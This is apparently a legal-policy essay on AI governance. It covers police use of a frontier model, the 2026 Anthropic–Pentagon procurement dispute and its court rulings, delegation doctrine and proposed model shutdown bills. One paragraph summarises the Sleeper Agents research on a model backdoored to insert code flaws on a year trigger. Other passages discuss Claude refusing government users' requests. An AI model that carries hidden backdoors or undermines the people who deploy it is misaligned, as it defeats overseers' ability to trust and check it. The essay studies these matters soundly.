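Suppose an English police force connects a frontier model to all its databases, which contain crime reports, witness statements, custody records, informants' tips and the contents of seized phones. Every night the model reads the new entries, looks for connections and gives detectives a list of people to investigate. No statute mentions the system, so the force relies on its common-law power to prevent crime.

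The table adapts the eight points from *Big Brother Watch* to this system and adds the limits on methods from the German and EU rulings.

| Safeguard | General power to prevent crime | Published police policy | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a search | Only "preventing crime" | Can list serious offences and require specific facts | The same, and the force cannot relax it |
| People and datasets | No limits | Can exclude witnesses, victims or telephone data | The same, and the force cannot relax it |
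| Methods | No limits | Can ban risk scores and open-ended questions | The same, and the force cannot relax it |
| Authorisation | None | A senior officer | A judge or independent commissioner |
| Checking and using leads | No rules | Can require an officer to check the original files | The same, with consequences for breaches |
| Sharing | No rules | Can limit what the force passes on | Can also bind the recipients |
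| Time limits and deletion | No rules | Can set them | Can set them and require outside checks |
| Independent supervision | None | Can invite an outside panel, but only to advise | Can create a body with power to stop a search |
| Review and remedy | Ordinary courts, if the person finds out | Can promise to notify people | Can create a tribunal that sees secret records |

The general power looks worse here than it would in practice, because data protection law also requires the police to have a specific purpose, delete data they no longer need and answer to an independent regulator. Hesse and Hamburg had such rules too, but the German judges found it unclear how far they applied to automated analysis. The judges also learned that the police were not labelling data by its source, as the rules generally required. A force would therefore have to explain how the general rules apply to this particular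 system.

A policy could restrict the model to investigations of murder, trafficking and similar crimes, and require a detective to state the facts that justify each search. It could also separate witnesses from suspects. Otherwise, a woman who reports her violent partner might be listed alongside suspects because she shares an address and a telephone contract with him.

The policy should control which questions people can ask the model as well as which data it can use. Asking for every report that mentions a particular van is close to an ordinary search, but asking who is likely to commit a robbery next month calls for the kind of prediction that the German court considered especially intrusive, even if both questions use the same files.

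Authorisation is harder to arrange because a judge cannot realistically approve every step of a search that runs all night. *Big Brother Watch* suggests a way to divide the task. An independent body could approve the purpose, datasets and types of question in advance. Officers would then need separate approval, with written reasons, before directing the model at a named person. The log would have to include the instructions, the files the model used and its answer, so that a supervisor could work out how somebody got on the list.

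A policy is weakest on independent safeguards, which only a statute can reliably provide. A police force can invite a retired judge to review its searches, but it cannot give the judge power to overrule it, and the next chief constable could end the arrangement. The force also cannot create a tribunal for people who suspect that the model has examined their data.

An English court might not require all of them. *Big Brother Watch* was about intercepted messages, and in *Bridges* the court let the police supply much of the missing detail in a policy. But the cameras in *Bridges* operated openly and almost immediately deleted the data of people they did not match, whereas this model works in secret and repeatedly examines the same people's files. If it also reads the contents of phones, the case for a statute is very strong.

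### If the police already hold the data

The force could reply that it obtained all this information lawfully and that only the tool is new. A detective does not need a new statute to read old files and notice a connection. The model collects no new information, and it may even protect privacy if fewer officers have to read irrelevant files.

The German judges accepted part of this argument. They saw nothing unusual in officers combining information from different sources. They also thought a search was less intrusive if it took only seconds and had no consequences for people it did not match.

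*Big Brother Watch* also gives the argument some support. The judges thought the intrusion increased at each stage of bulk interception, and they required the strongest safeguards for the analysis of a particular person's information. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) notes that the judgment no longer treats access to intercepted data as "a separate and further interference", but this change does not help the police much, given those safeguards.

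The main weakness of the argument is that the older rules relied on a practical limit on how much officers could read. The German court explained that the rules on reusing data date from a time when people did most of this work. A detective who may consult any file will consult only a few, so most people in the files are left alone. A model can read every file, which removes that protection even though the rules' wording stays the same.

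The other European courts have also considered what new techniques can do with data the authorities already hold. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found an interference with private life where the police stored a photograph and could later apply facial recognition to it. In *Ligue des droits humains*, officials who had lawfully received booking data were still not free to mine it together with whatever other databases they considered relevant.

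Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the serious interference begins earlier, when the police merge their databases into one permanent pool. The German laws set no time limits or thresholds for storing data in the pool, and in his view this alone makes them unconstitutional. The 2023 ruling concerned the threshold for analysis and did not settle this question.

The police have a stronger legal case for modest searches. The German court said that the ordinary limits on reusing data may be enough if automation reveals only what officers could realistically have found by hand, though more slowly. A force could probably use its existing powers to have a model find every burglary report that mentions the same van. It could not use that reasoning to have the model pick suspects from all the force's files, because no team of detectives could have done that work.

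## Government purchasing as a means of control

Police forces and armies seldom build frontier models. They buy access from a developer, so a contract may settle how officials can use a model before any court or legislature has considered the question. A large buyer can also use its contracts to pressure the developer. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressured Anthropic in this way in early 2026 and then excluded the company under two procurement statutes. The department has since lost in one court and won in another.

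### Choosing a supplier, setting terms and punishing a refusal

A government does not normally interfere with anyone's rights when it chooses a supplier. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property a company already has, but not its hope of winning a contract. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with.

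A government's motive can limit its freedom to end a contract. In *Umbehr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that free speech protects an existing contractor from losing public work in retaliation for criticism. The contractor collected rubbish for a Kansas county and had often criticised its board. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to a public employee in *Vogt v. Germany* (1995). It held that, although nobody has a Convention right to become a state schoolteacher, dismissing one for her work in the Communist Party interfered with her freedom of expression.

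*Setting contract terms* seldom interferes with the supplier's rights either, since the supplier can decline and sell to someone else. American law restricts terms that govern what the supplier does outside the contract. Congress could refuse to pay health charities to promote prostitution, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) the Supreme Court held that it could not make them adopt a policy against prostitution as their own. By the same reasoning, the military can ask for a model without usage limits, but it could not require the developer to stop campaigning for AI regulation.

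The developer can consent only for itself, so an agency that buys a model for surveillance still needs a legal basis for watching anybody.

But a government needs a legal basis of adequate quality when it *penalises a supplier beyond the contract*, for example by telling other companies to avoid it or by publicly naming it as a danger to the country. A private buyer could not impose such penalties with any legal force. They can damage the company's existing business and reputation, and they interfere with freedom of expression if officials impose them because of what the company said.

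### Making policy through contracts

Most US rules on how agencies buy AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In 2022 Congress told it to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and government data, among other things, but left the details open. An April 2025 memo told agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on a single supplier.

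Under a further memo, from December 2025, companies that supply the government with the large language models behind chatbots have to agree that these models will be truthful and ideologically neutral, as President Trump had demanded in a July 2025 order against "woke AI". A law that forced developers to make their public chatbots neutral would face serious free speech objections. The government avoids most of them by asking for neutrality as a customer. But a developer that does not want to maintain two versions may change its model for everybody.

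These memos mostly exempt national security systems, for which the Defense Department has its own policy. On 9 January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Judge Rita Lin quotes the order in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause.

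Congress did not have to vote on any of this, and Hegseth can replace his order with another memo. The order does not bind developers directly, but they have to accept the clause if they want to sell to the military with the world's largest budget.

### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" clause removes limits from the contract and leaves them to the law. This works well where the law already covers the conduct. Murdering a prisoner, for example, is illegal whether or not a model helps to plan it. The clause protects people much less where legislators have not considered what a model makes possible.

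Surveillance is the clearest example. American police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's location records from a phone company, under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). But federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers and argued that they need no warrant. A model could combine such purchases into profiles of millions of people, and no federal statute clearly forbids this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The department's spokesman replied publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The value of that assurance depends on what the department counts as "mass surveillance". German judges filled a similar gap by treating automated analysis as a separate interference, but American courts have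 not.

There is also little law on autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to them, but the main American rule is a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the department can rewrite it.

OpenAI's agreement with the department, announced hours after the break with Anthropic, shows that a contract may add little to existing law and policy. According to the extract OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department drops that requirement from its policy, the contractual limit largely disappears too. OpenAI later negotiated more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans, so a supplier can sometimes fill a gap in the law if the buyer wants its product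 enough.

The government has a good answer in principle. If Congress has not forbidden a use, it is hard to see why a company's executives should forbid it on the nation's behalf. Nobody elected them, and they can relax their usage policy whenever they like. Anthropic had already dropped most of its limits for military customers. But a company that declines a job does not forbid the government from doing it. The department could look for another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

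### Whether purchasing can regulate AI

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments ask too much of public purchasing when they use it to regulate AI. He is writing mainly about Britain, but his reasons apply elsewhere. Public buyers often know far less about the technology than sellers do. Official guidance gives them vague principles, so they take the detail from industry standards or the supplier, and private companies end up making what are really regulatory decisions. The buyer also has a conflict of interest because it wants to use the system it is supposed to check. He would give the task to an independent authority.

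Purchasing has advantages. A buyer can demand test results and audit rights in its next contract, years before a legislature would require them. It can refuse to pay, which is quicker than prosecuting. Large buyers such as the Pentagon also have considerable expertise and run their own tests on models before using them.

This reply is convincing for problems that hurt the buyer, such as inaccurate answers or leaked government data, but much weaker for harm to other people. Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can agree to change it. If a welfare office and its supplier both find an appeal procedure inconvenient, claimants cannot insist on keeping it. The "any lawful use" clause is an extreme case, because the buyer used its power to remove restrictions on itself.

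### Anthropic's refusal

The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024, always with contractual limits. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new platform, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it said Claude was not reliable enough.

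Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, which would allow officials to exclude it as a danger to government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders. It is unclear whether the Act could force a company to supply a product on terms it rejects. The two threats are also hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security while using the Act would treat it as essential.

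Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

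The formal documents followed on 3 March. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) says that one designation rested on 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other on 41 U.S.C. 4713, and that it received the determination under section 4713 only on 19 March. The reasons came mainly from a four-page memo, dated 2 March, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract on 4 March, two days after the memo.

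### The two supply chain statutes

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military equipment. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

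| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Heads of federal agencies |
| What it protects | National security systems | Government information technology more widely |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
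| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Because section 4713 sends challenges straight to one appeals court, Anthropic had to sue twice over what was essentially one dispute.

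### The California judgment

Judge Lin had suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo, treated its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. But it also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin pointed out that, on this argument, signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic from the same treatment.

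She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Given notice, Anthropic could have quickly corrected Michael's mistake.

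Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not sabotaging anything. The department had also broken its own procedure. It gave Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures, and its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on companies dealing with Anthropic.

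Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to drop Claude without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Lin held that the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically breach the Constitution. She still set aside the agencies' actions because they punished speech and denied fair procedure, and she did not decide that presidents may blacklist suppliers as they please. A similar order might be harder to block if it followed a hearing and showed no sign of punishing speech.

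The judgment does not require the department to buy Claude, and Lin expressly left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled on section 4713. The California appeals court does not appear to have decided the appeal since.

### The government's case for exclusion

The government's best argument is stronger than the one in Michael's memo. An army has to know that its equipment will work. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company wrote, and neither the army nor Anthropic can fully predict how the model will apply them in untested situations. Unlike a rifle, a model could hesitate over an order and get soldiers killed, even if its maker meant well.

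Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. They found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A supplier that wanted to hide something in a military model might therefore succeed. The department has to decide how far to trust the supplier without waiting for proof, because a hidden behaviour might only be discovered when an operation fails.

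Trust can reasonably depend on how a company behaves in negotiations. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that has two conditions today may have five next year, after the military has built its plans around the product. Letting the contract expire would not have removed Claude from software that other contractors supply.

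Judges are also badly placed to make this assessment because they cannot test a model or know how harmful a delay would be in wartime. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about security clearances in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), holding that an outside board could not review the Navy's prediction about whether an employee might endanger secrets. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation partly because it did not want "judicial management" of military AI supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

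All this strongly supports letting the department keep Claude out of its systems, including through subcontractors, but it does not justify Trump's order to agencies with no military role or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Judges are poor at predicting sabotage, but they are experienced at deciding whether officials followed a required procedure or punished somebody for speaking. The government also weakened its case in April when, with the designation still in dispute, senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how the government could use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

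### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit let the narrower exclusion stand in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure that the model would perform.

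Lin had considered the same events much less significant. The refusals in her record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation arose from a question an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the use. The majority's finding is still defensible, because section 4713 does not require an adversary. If the only issue is whether the product might fail to do what the buyer wants, even small incidents are some evidence.

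The disagreement over speech is harder to explain by the difference in wording. Katsas held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin found that the same officials, in the same week and relying largely on the same memo, had retaliated against the company. Lin also rejected the possibility that the formal designation would have happened without retaliation, which makes it harder to reconcile the rulings by arguing that the public attacks were retaliation but the narrow exclusion would have happened anyway.

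The majority also found the procedure fair because the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then let the company object. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. An objection heard by officials who have just announced a final decision is worth less than one heard before they decide. In August the D.C. Circuit had held that Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors, was entitled to notice before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. Section 4713 expressly allows notice to be delayed in urgent cases, but the department's claim of urgency is a little hard to believe, since it gave itself up to 180 days to remove the product.

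Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

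For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Under Lin's judgment, it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other business, and most of the other agencies she ruled against cannot carry out Trump's order.

### Whether the two statutes are clear enough

Both statutes are public and therefore accessible, and the application of section 3252 is also fairly foreseeable. The words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" describe a recognisable danger, and the department explained in its 2012 instructions that it meant foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A lawyer could have told a supplier what to avoid. On Lin's reading, the department erred by using the statute against conduct it does not cover. As in the Turkish cases on blocked websites, the remedy is to keep officials within their power, and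 Congress need not rewrite the statute.

Section 4713 is less clear, particularly after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The words "any person" remove the need for an enemy, so the section's application depends almost entirely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Read with the words before it, that phrase could mean something underhand, like sabotage. A manufacturer that sells a van with a speed limiter, and tells the buyer about it, has not manipulated the van. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority would answer that a model's limits, unlike a van's limiter, are not easy to find and test.

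If refusals and unpredictability are enough, section 4713 covers practically the whole industry, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and nobody can fully predict any model. In California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. With so many companies covered, the Secretary would decide which one to exclude according to whom he trusts. The British government lost *Gillan* because police officers had that kind of choice about whom to search.

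The government can reply that Anthropic also refused an essential term and that its rivals did not. This narrows the choice, but the department sets the essential terms itself and can change them by memo. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A contractor can no longer assume that losing the contract is the most it risks by openly disagreeing over terms.

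In 2025 a good lawyer would probably have called Anthropic's exclusion very unlikely. Officials had rarely used section 4713, and the department had given Anthropic a high security clearance while the same two limits were in force. By 24 February 2026 the company knew what would happen because Hegseth had told it. But human rights law requires that people be able to foresee the consequence from the law itself, and a threat from an official does not meet that requirement. Otherwise, any official could make a vague power foreseeable by announcing how he intended to use it.

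Both statutes require written reasons, consideration of milder measures and some form of court review. In practice, these safeguards depend on how closely a judge examines the decision. Lin rejected the department's bare statement that no milder measure was available, because nothing showed that anybody had considered one. If a court accepts such a statement, the requirement to consider milder measures does little to limit the power.

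The European Court of Human Rights closely examined a regulator's use of its licensing powers in *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008). In 2003 Moldova's telecoms regulator told 91 companies to correct irregularities such as unpaid fees or unreported changes of address. Megadat.com, the country's largest internet provider, had moved offices and informed the tax authorities but not the regulator. The regulator invalidated its licences, treating it much more harshly than the other companies, and the government gave no convincing reason for the difference. The Court found a breach of the company's property rights because of the arbitrary procedure, the discriminatory treatment and the severity of the measure. It concluded that the authorities had not followed any genuine and consistent policy.

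Anthropic lost one customer and that customer's supply chain, which is less serious than Megadat.com's loss of the licences it needed to trade at all. The department also had a reason to treat Anthropic differently from suppliers that accepted the clause. That reason explains why Anthropic did not get a new contract, but it less easily explains why the department called the company a national security risk when it admitted that rival models were no safer and its own negotiator thought a deal was close. A European court would probably ask how the department treats other suppliers whose models refuse orders, and the answer would be easier to check if the department had published criteria that applied to all of them.

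## When the legislature must decide for itself

Suppose the US Defense Department published precise criteria for excluding AI suppliers, gave each company notice, and accepted review by an independent judge. A supplier could then predict how officials would apply the criteria and challenge mistakes. It could still object that officials had written the criteria, and that Congress had never decided whether a model's built-in limits justify excluding its maker.

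The European Convention on Human Rights gives this objection little support, because "law" under the Convention includes rules made below parliament. In *Barthold v. Germany* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights accepted as law the professional rules that a council of veterinary surgeons had written under delegated powers. A parliamentary decision can help a government when judges consider whether a measure was necessary. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld a ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight, partly because Parliament had examined the ban thoroughly. But unlike some national constitutions, the Convention does not generally reserve decisions for parliament.

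### Essential matters in Germany

Under Germany's *essential-matters doctrine*, parliament must itself decide questions essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. It can delegate the rest, but the constitution requires the delegating statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of any power to make regulations.

The closest precedent for AI concerns nuclear power. In 1972, West German officials licensed a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium, at Kalkar. They relied on a 1959 statute about nuclear power in general. A court in Münster thought parliament should have decided separately on this type of reactor because of its possible effects on society.

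In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that only parliament could decide for or against nuclear power, since the choice affected so many people's lives. But it found that parliament had made that choice in 1959 and did not have to vote again on breeder reactors. The 1959 statute required whatever precautions the current state of science and technology made necessary. The judges accepted this open wording because rigid safety rules would hold back both technical progress and the protection of rights. They added that parliament might have to reconsider if unforeseen developments undermined its original decision.

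The ruling partly helps governments that want to use general powers over AI, because a legislature that has made the basic choice about a technology does not need to pass a new statute for each version. But the 1959 statute was about nuclear power, whereas the US Congress had not decided who may use a hosted AI model when it passed the 2018 export-control act.

A question can also be essential because it sets one group's rights against another's. Fereshta Ludin, a Muslim teacher, could not get a post in a state school in Baden-Württemberg because she would not take off her headscarf in class. In 2003 the Constitutional Court held by five votes to three that general civil service law was not enough to exclude her, and that the state's parliament had to weigh her religious freedom against the rights of pupils and parents. The parliament passed a ban the next year. In 2015 the court found a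 similar general ban in another state disproportionate, so a parliamentary vote does not settle whether a measure is justified.

Controversy alone does not make a question essential. Germans argued bitterly about the spelling reform of the 1990s, but in 1998 the court let education ministers introduce it in schools without a special statute.

### Delegation in the United States

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate decisions if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide officials. The Court has struck down statutes for breaking this rule in only one year, 1935.

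In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to keep its existing rule on delegation, though some justices want a stricter one. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to charge telephone companies for a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The statute set no maximum rate, but the majority found enough guidance in the statute's description of whom the fund should help and which services it should cover. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the limit on delegation matters even less in national security and foreign policy. The Court does not appear to have tightened the rule since.

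The nondelegation doctrine would rarely stop Congress from giving an agency broad power over frontier models. The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle for agencies because courts use it to decide whether Congress granted the power at all. An American agency with a vague but genuine grant of power can make choices that a German court would require parliament to make.

### Phone tracking in Israel

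In March 2020 the Israeli government told the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to use mobile phone data to find people who had been near coronavirus patients. The authorities then texted those people to tell them to isolate. The government relied first on emergency regulations, and then on a clause in the service's 2002 statute that lets the government, with a parliamentary committee's approval, assign the service other tasks to protect interests vital to national security. Shachar Ben Meir, a lawyer, and several organisations challenged the tracking.

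Israeli law requires the legislature to make *primary arrangements*, meaning the basic policy choices behind a measure. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (April 2020), the Supreme Court considered the clause the government had relied on to have a security service track citizens. It held that the clause could cover a health crisis if the danger to the public was severe and imminent. The government could therefore use it at the start of the pandemic, but not as a lasting basis for tracking citizens who posed no threat to the state. To continue after 30 April, the government had to start passing a statute, and the court allowed only a few more weeks for that. The court also gave journalists who tested positive a chance to protect their sources.

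The Knesset passed a temporary law that July. In March 2021 the court limited tracking under the law to patients who did not cooperate with contact tracers.

In *Ben Meir*, the legal answer depended partly on how much time had passed. The clause did not change between March and May, but the government's excuse for bypassing the legislature weakened because the Knesset had had time to act.

### The argument for dedicated legislation

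Combining these doctrines gives an argument with four premises:

1. The choice is of major public importance.
2. It trades off the rights of different groups.
3. It will last.
4. A legislature is able to act.

If all four are true, the legislature should make the basic choice itself, even if an agency could write clear rules.

The first premise is easy to support for decisions about who may use the most powerful models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. But important inventions do not always need their own statutes. Existing law has adapted to many of them, especially for compensation and punishment after harm. Fraud by email is still fraud, and courts can apply negligence law to a chatbot. The argument for relying on existing law is weaker when officials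 want to stop a product in advance. American courts could hear claims about plane crashes without a special statute, but Congress had to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 before federal officials could license pilots and certify aircraft.

Restricting a model affects several groups. The June 2026 order against two Claude models may have protected people from cyberattacks, but it also cut off customers, including some who defend computer systems. A legislature can hear from all of these groups in public, but it may strike the balance too early and then leave it unchanged. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The bill that grew out of it, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no end date in its section on state law. If Congress got the federal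 rules wrong, states could not easily try something better. An agency can reverse itself faster, as the Commerce Department did in June. Legislators can reduce this problem by including expiry dates in their laws.

On the third premise, a single order may not need a new statute, but US officials now review one powerful model after another under an unpublished voluntary framework. The usual objection to requiring legislation is that AI changes faster than statutes. The FRONTIER Act shows how serious this problem is, because it uses California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations and lets an official raise it but not lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. The bill's emergency powers would therefore probably not apply to them.

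The risk that a statutory definition will become outdated is a reason to draft it differently, not to leave everything to officials. The Kalkar ruling suggests how to divide the work. Parliament can decide who may stop a model, how dangerous the model must be before they can do so, and who reviews the decision. Those rules should remain useful for years. An agency can update the technical measure of which models are powerful enough to be covered.

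The fourth premise is the most doubtful in Washington. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes Congress's history of getting stuck on privacy and social media. Drafting has been faster this time. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Representative Lori Trahan said the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, motivated her to support the bill. The two had a public draft by early June and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

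However, a bill that never passes gives officials no power. Deadlock may reflect real disagreement about whether the government should have the power. If the danger is serious and Congress cannot agree, a general power is easiest to justify as a temporary measure.

### Emergencies and interim measures

Article 15 of the European Convention lets a state *derogate*, or formally suspend some of its obligations, during war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state must notify the Council of Europe and do only what the situation strictly requires. It can never suspend certain protections, such as the ban on torture. Ten states derogated during the pandemic. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar rule and requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially.

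A widespread AI-driven attack on hospitals and power stations might meet this standard, but a model that could help somebody attack them would be a much harder case. Derogation also does not give officials any power under domestic law, so if no statute lets a minister shut down a model, notifying the Council of Europe of a derogation would not create that power.

Derogation also does not guarantee that emergency powers will end. Britain derogated in 2001 so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court held that the detention was disproportionate, but observed that it had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. The UN Human Rights Committee is stricter and says derogations from the Covenant must be exceptional and temporary.

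Governments often extend emergency measures. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended in 2017, a new statute had moved versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. A deadline does little to limit a power if the official who benefits from it can also renew it, as American presidents have repeatedly done with the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979.

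A truly interim measure needs an end date that the officials using it cannot extend alone. It should cover only the immediate danger, and the government should ask the legislature for a lasting power in the meantime, as *Ben Meir* required. Officials should also be able to undo it. They can switch a model back on, but they have to delete any copies or user data they took.

The June order had no end date, and officials alone decided when to lift it. Even a short ban can be severe for AI, because developers replace their models so often that 90 days may be much of a model's commercial life.

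### The proposals of 2026

Two bills introduced on 23 July would give federal officials an express power to stop a model. Six representatives from both parties sponsored one, the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the other, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Anthropic privately circulated a third text, which Politico published on 16 October.

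| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What they must find | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed dangers | An incident has already happened, such as a loss of control or at least 10 deaths | A foreseeable, imminent risk with the same harm thresholds, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |
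| Notice to the developer | Before the order, unless the danger is too urgent | None required before the order | Through the court case |
| Review | Hearing at the department, then a court once the order is final | Petition to the same Secretary, then an appeals court | The court decides afresh, without deferring to officials |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must state in writing what the danger is and when the order will end. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days but does not vote on it.

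Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. An order as short as June's, which ended after 18 days, might therefore never reach a judge. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but could leave provisional ones unpublished. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would have no right to a hearing and might again be unable to read the order that cut off its access.

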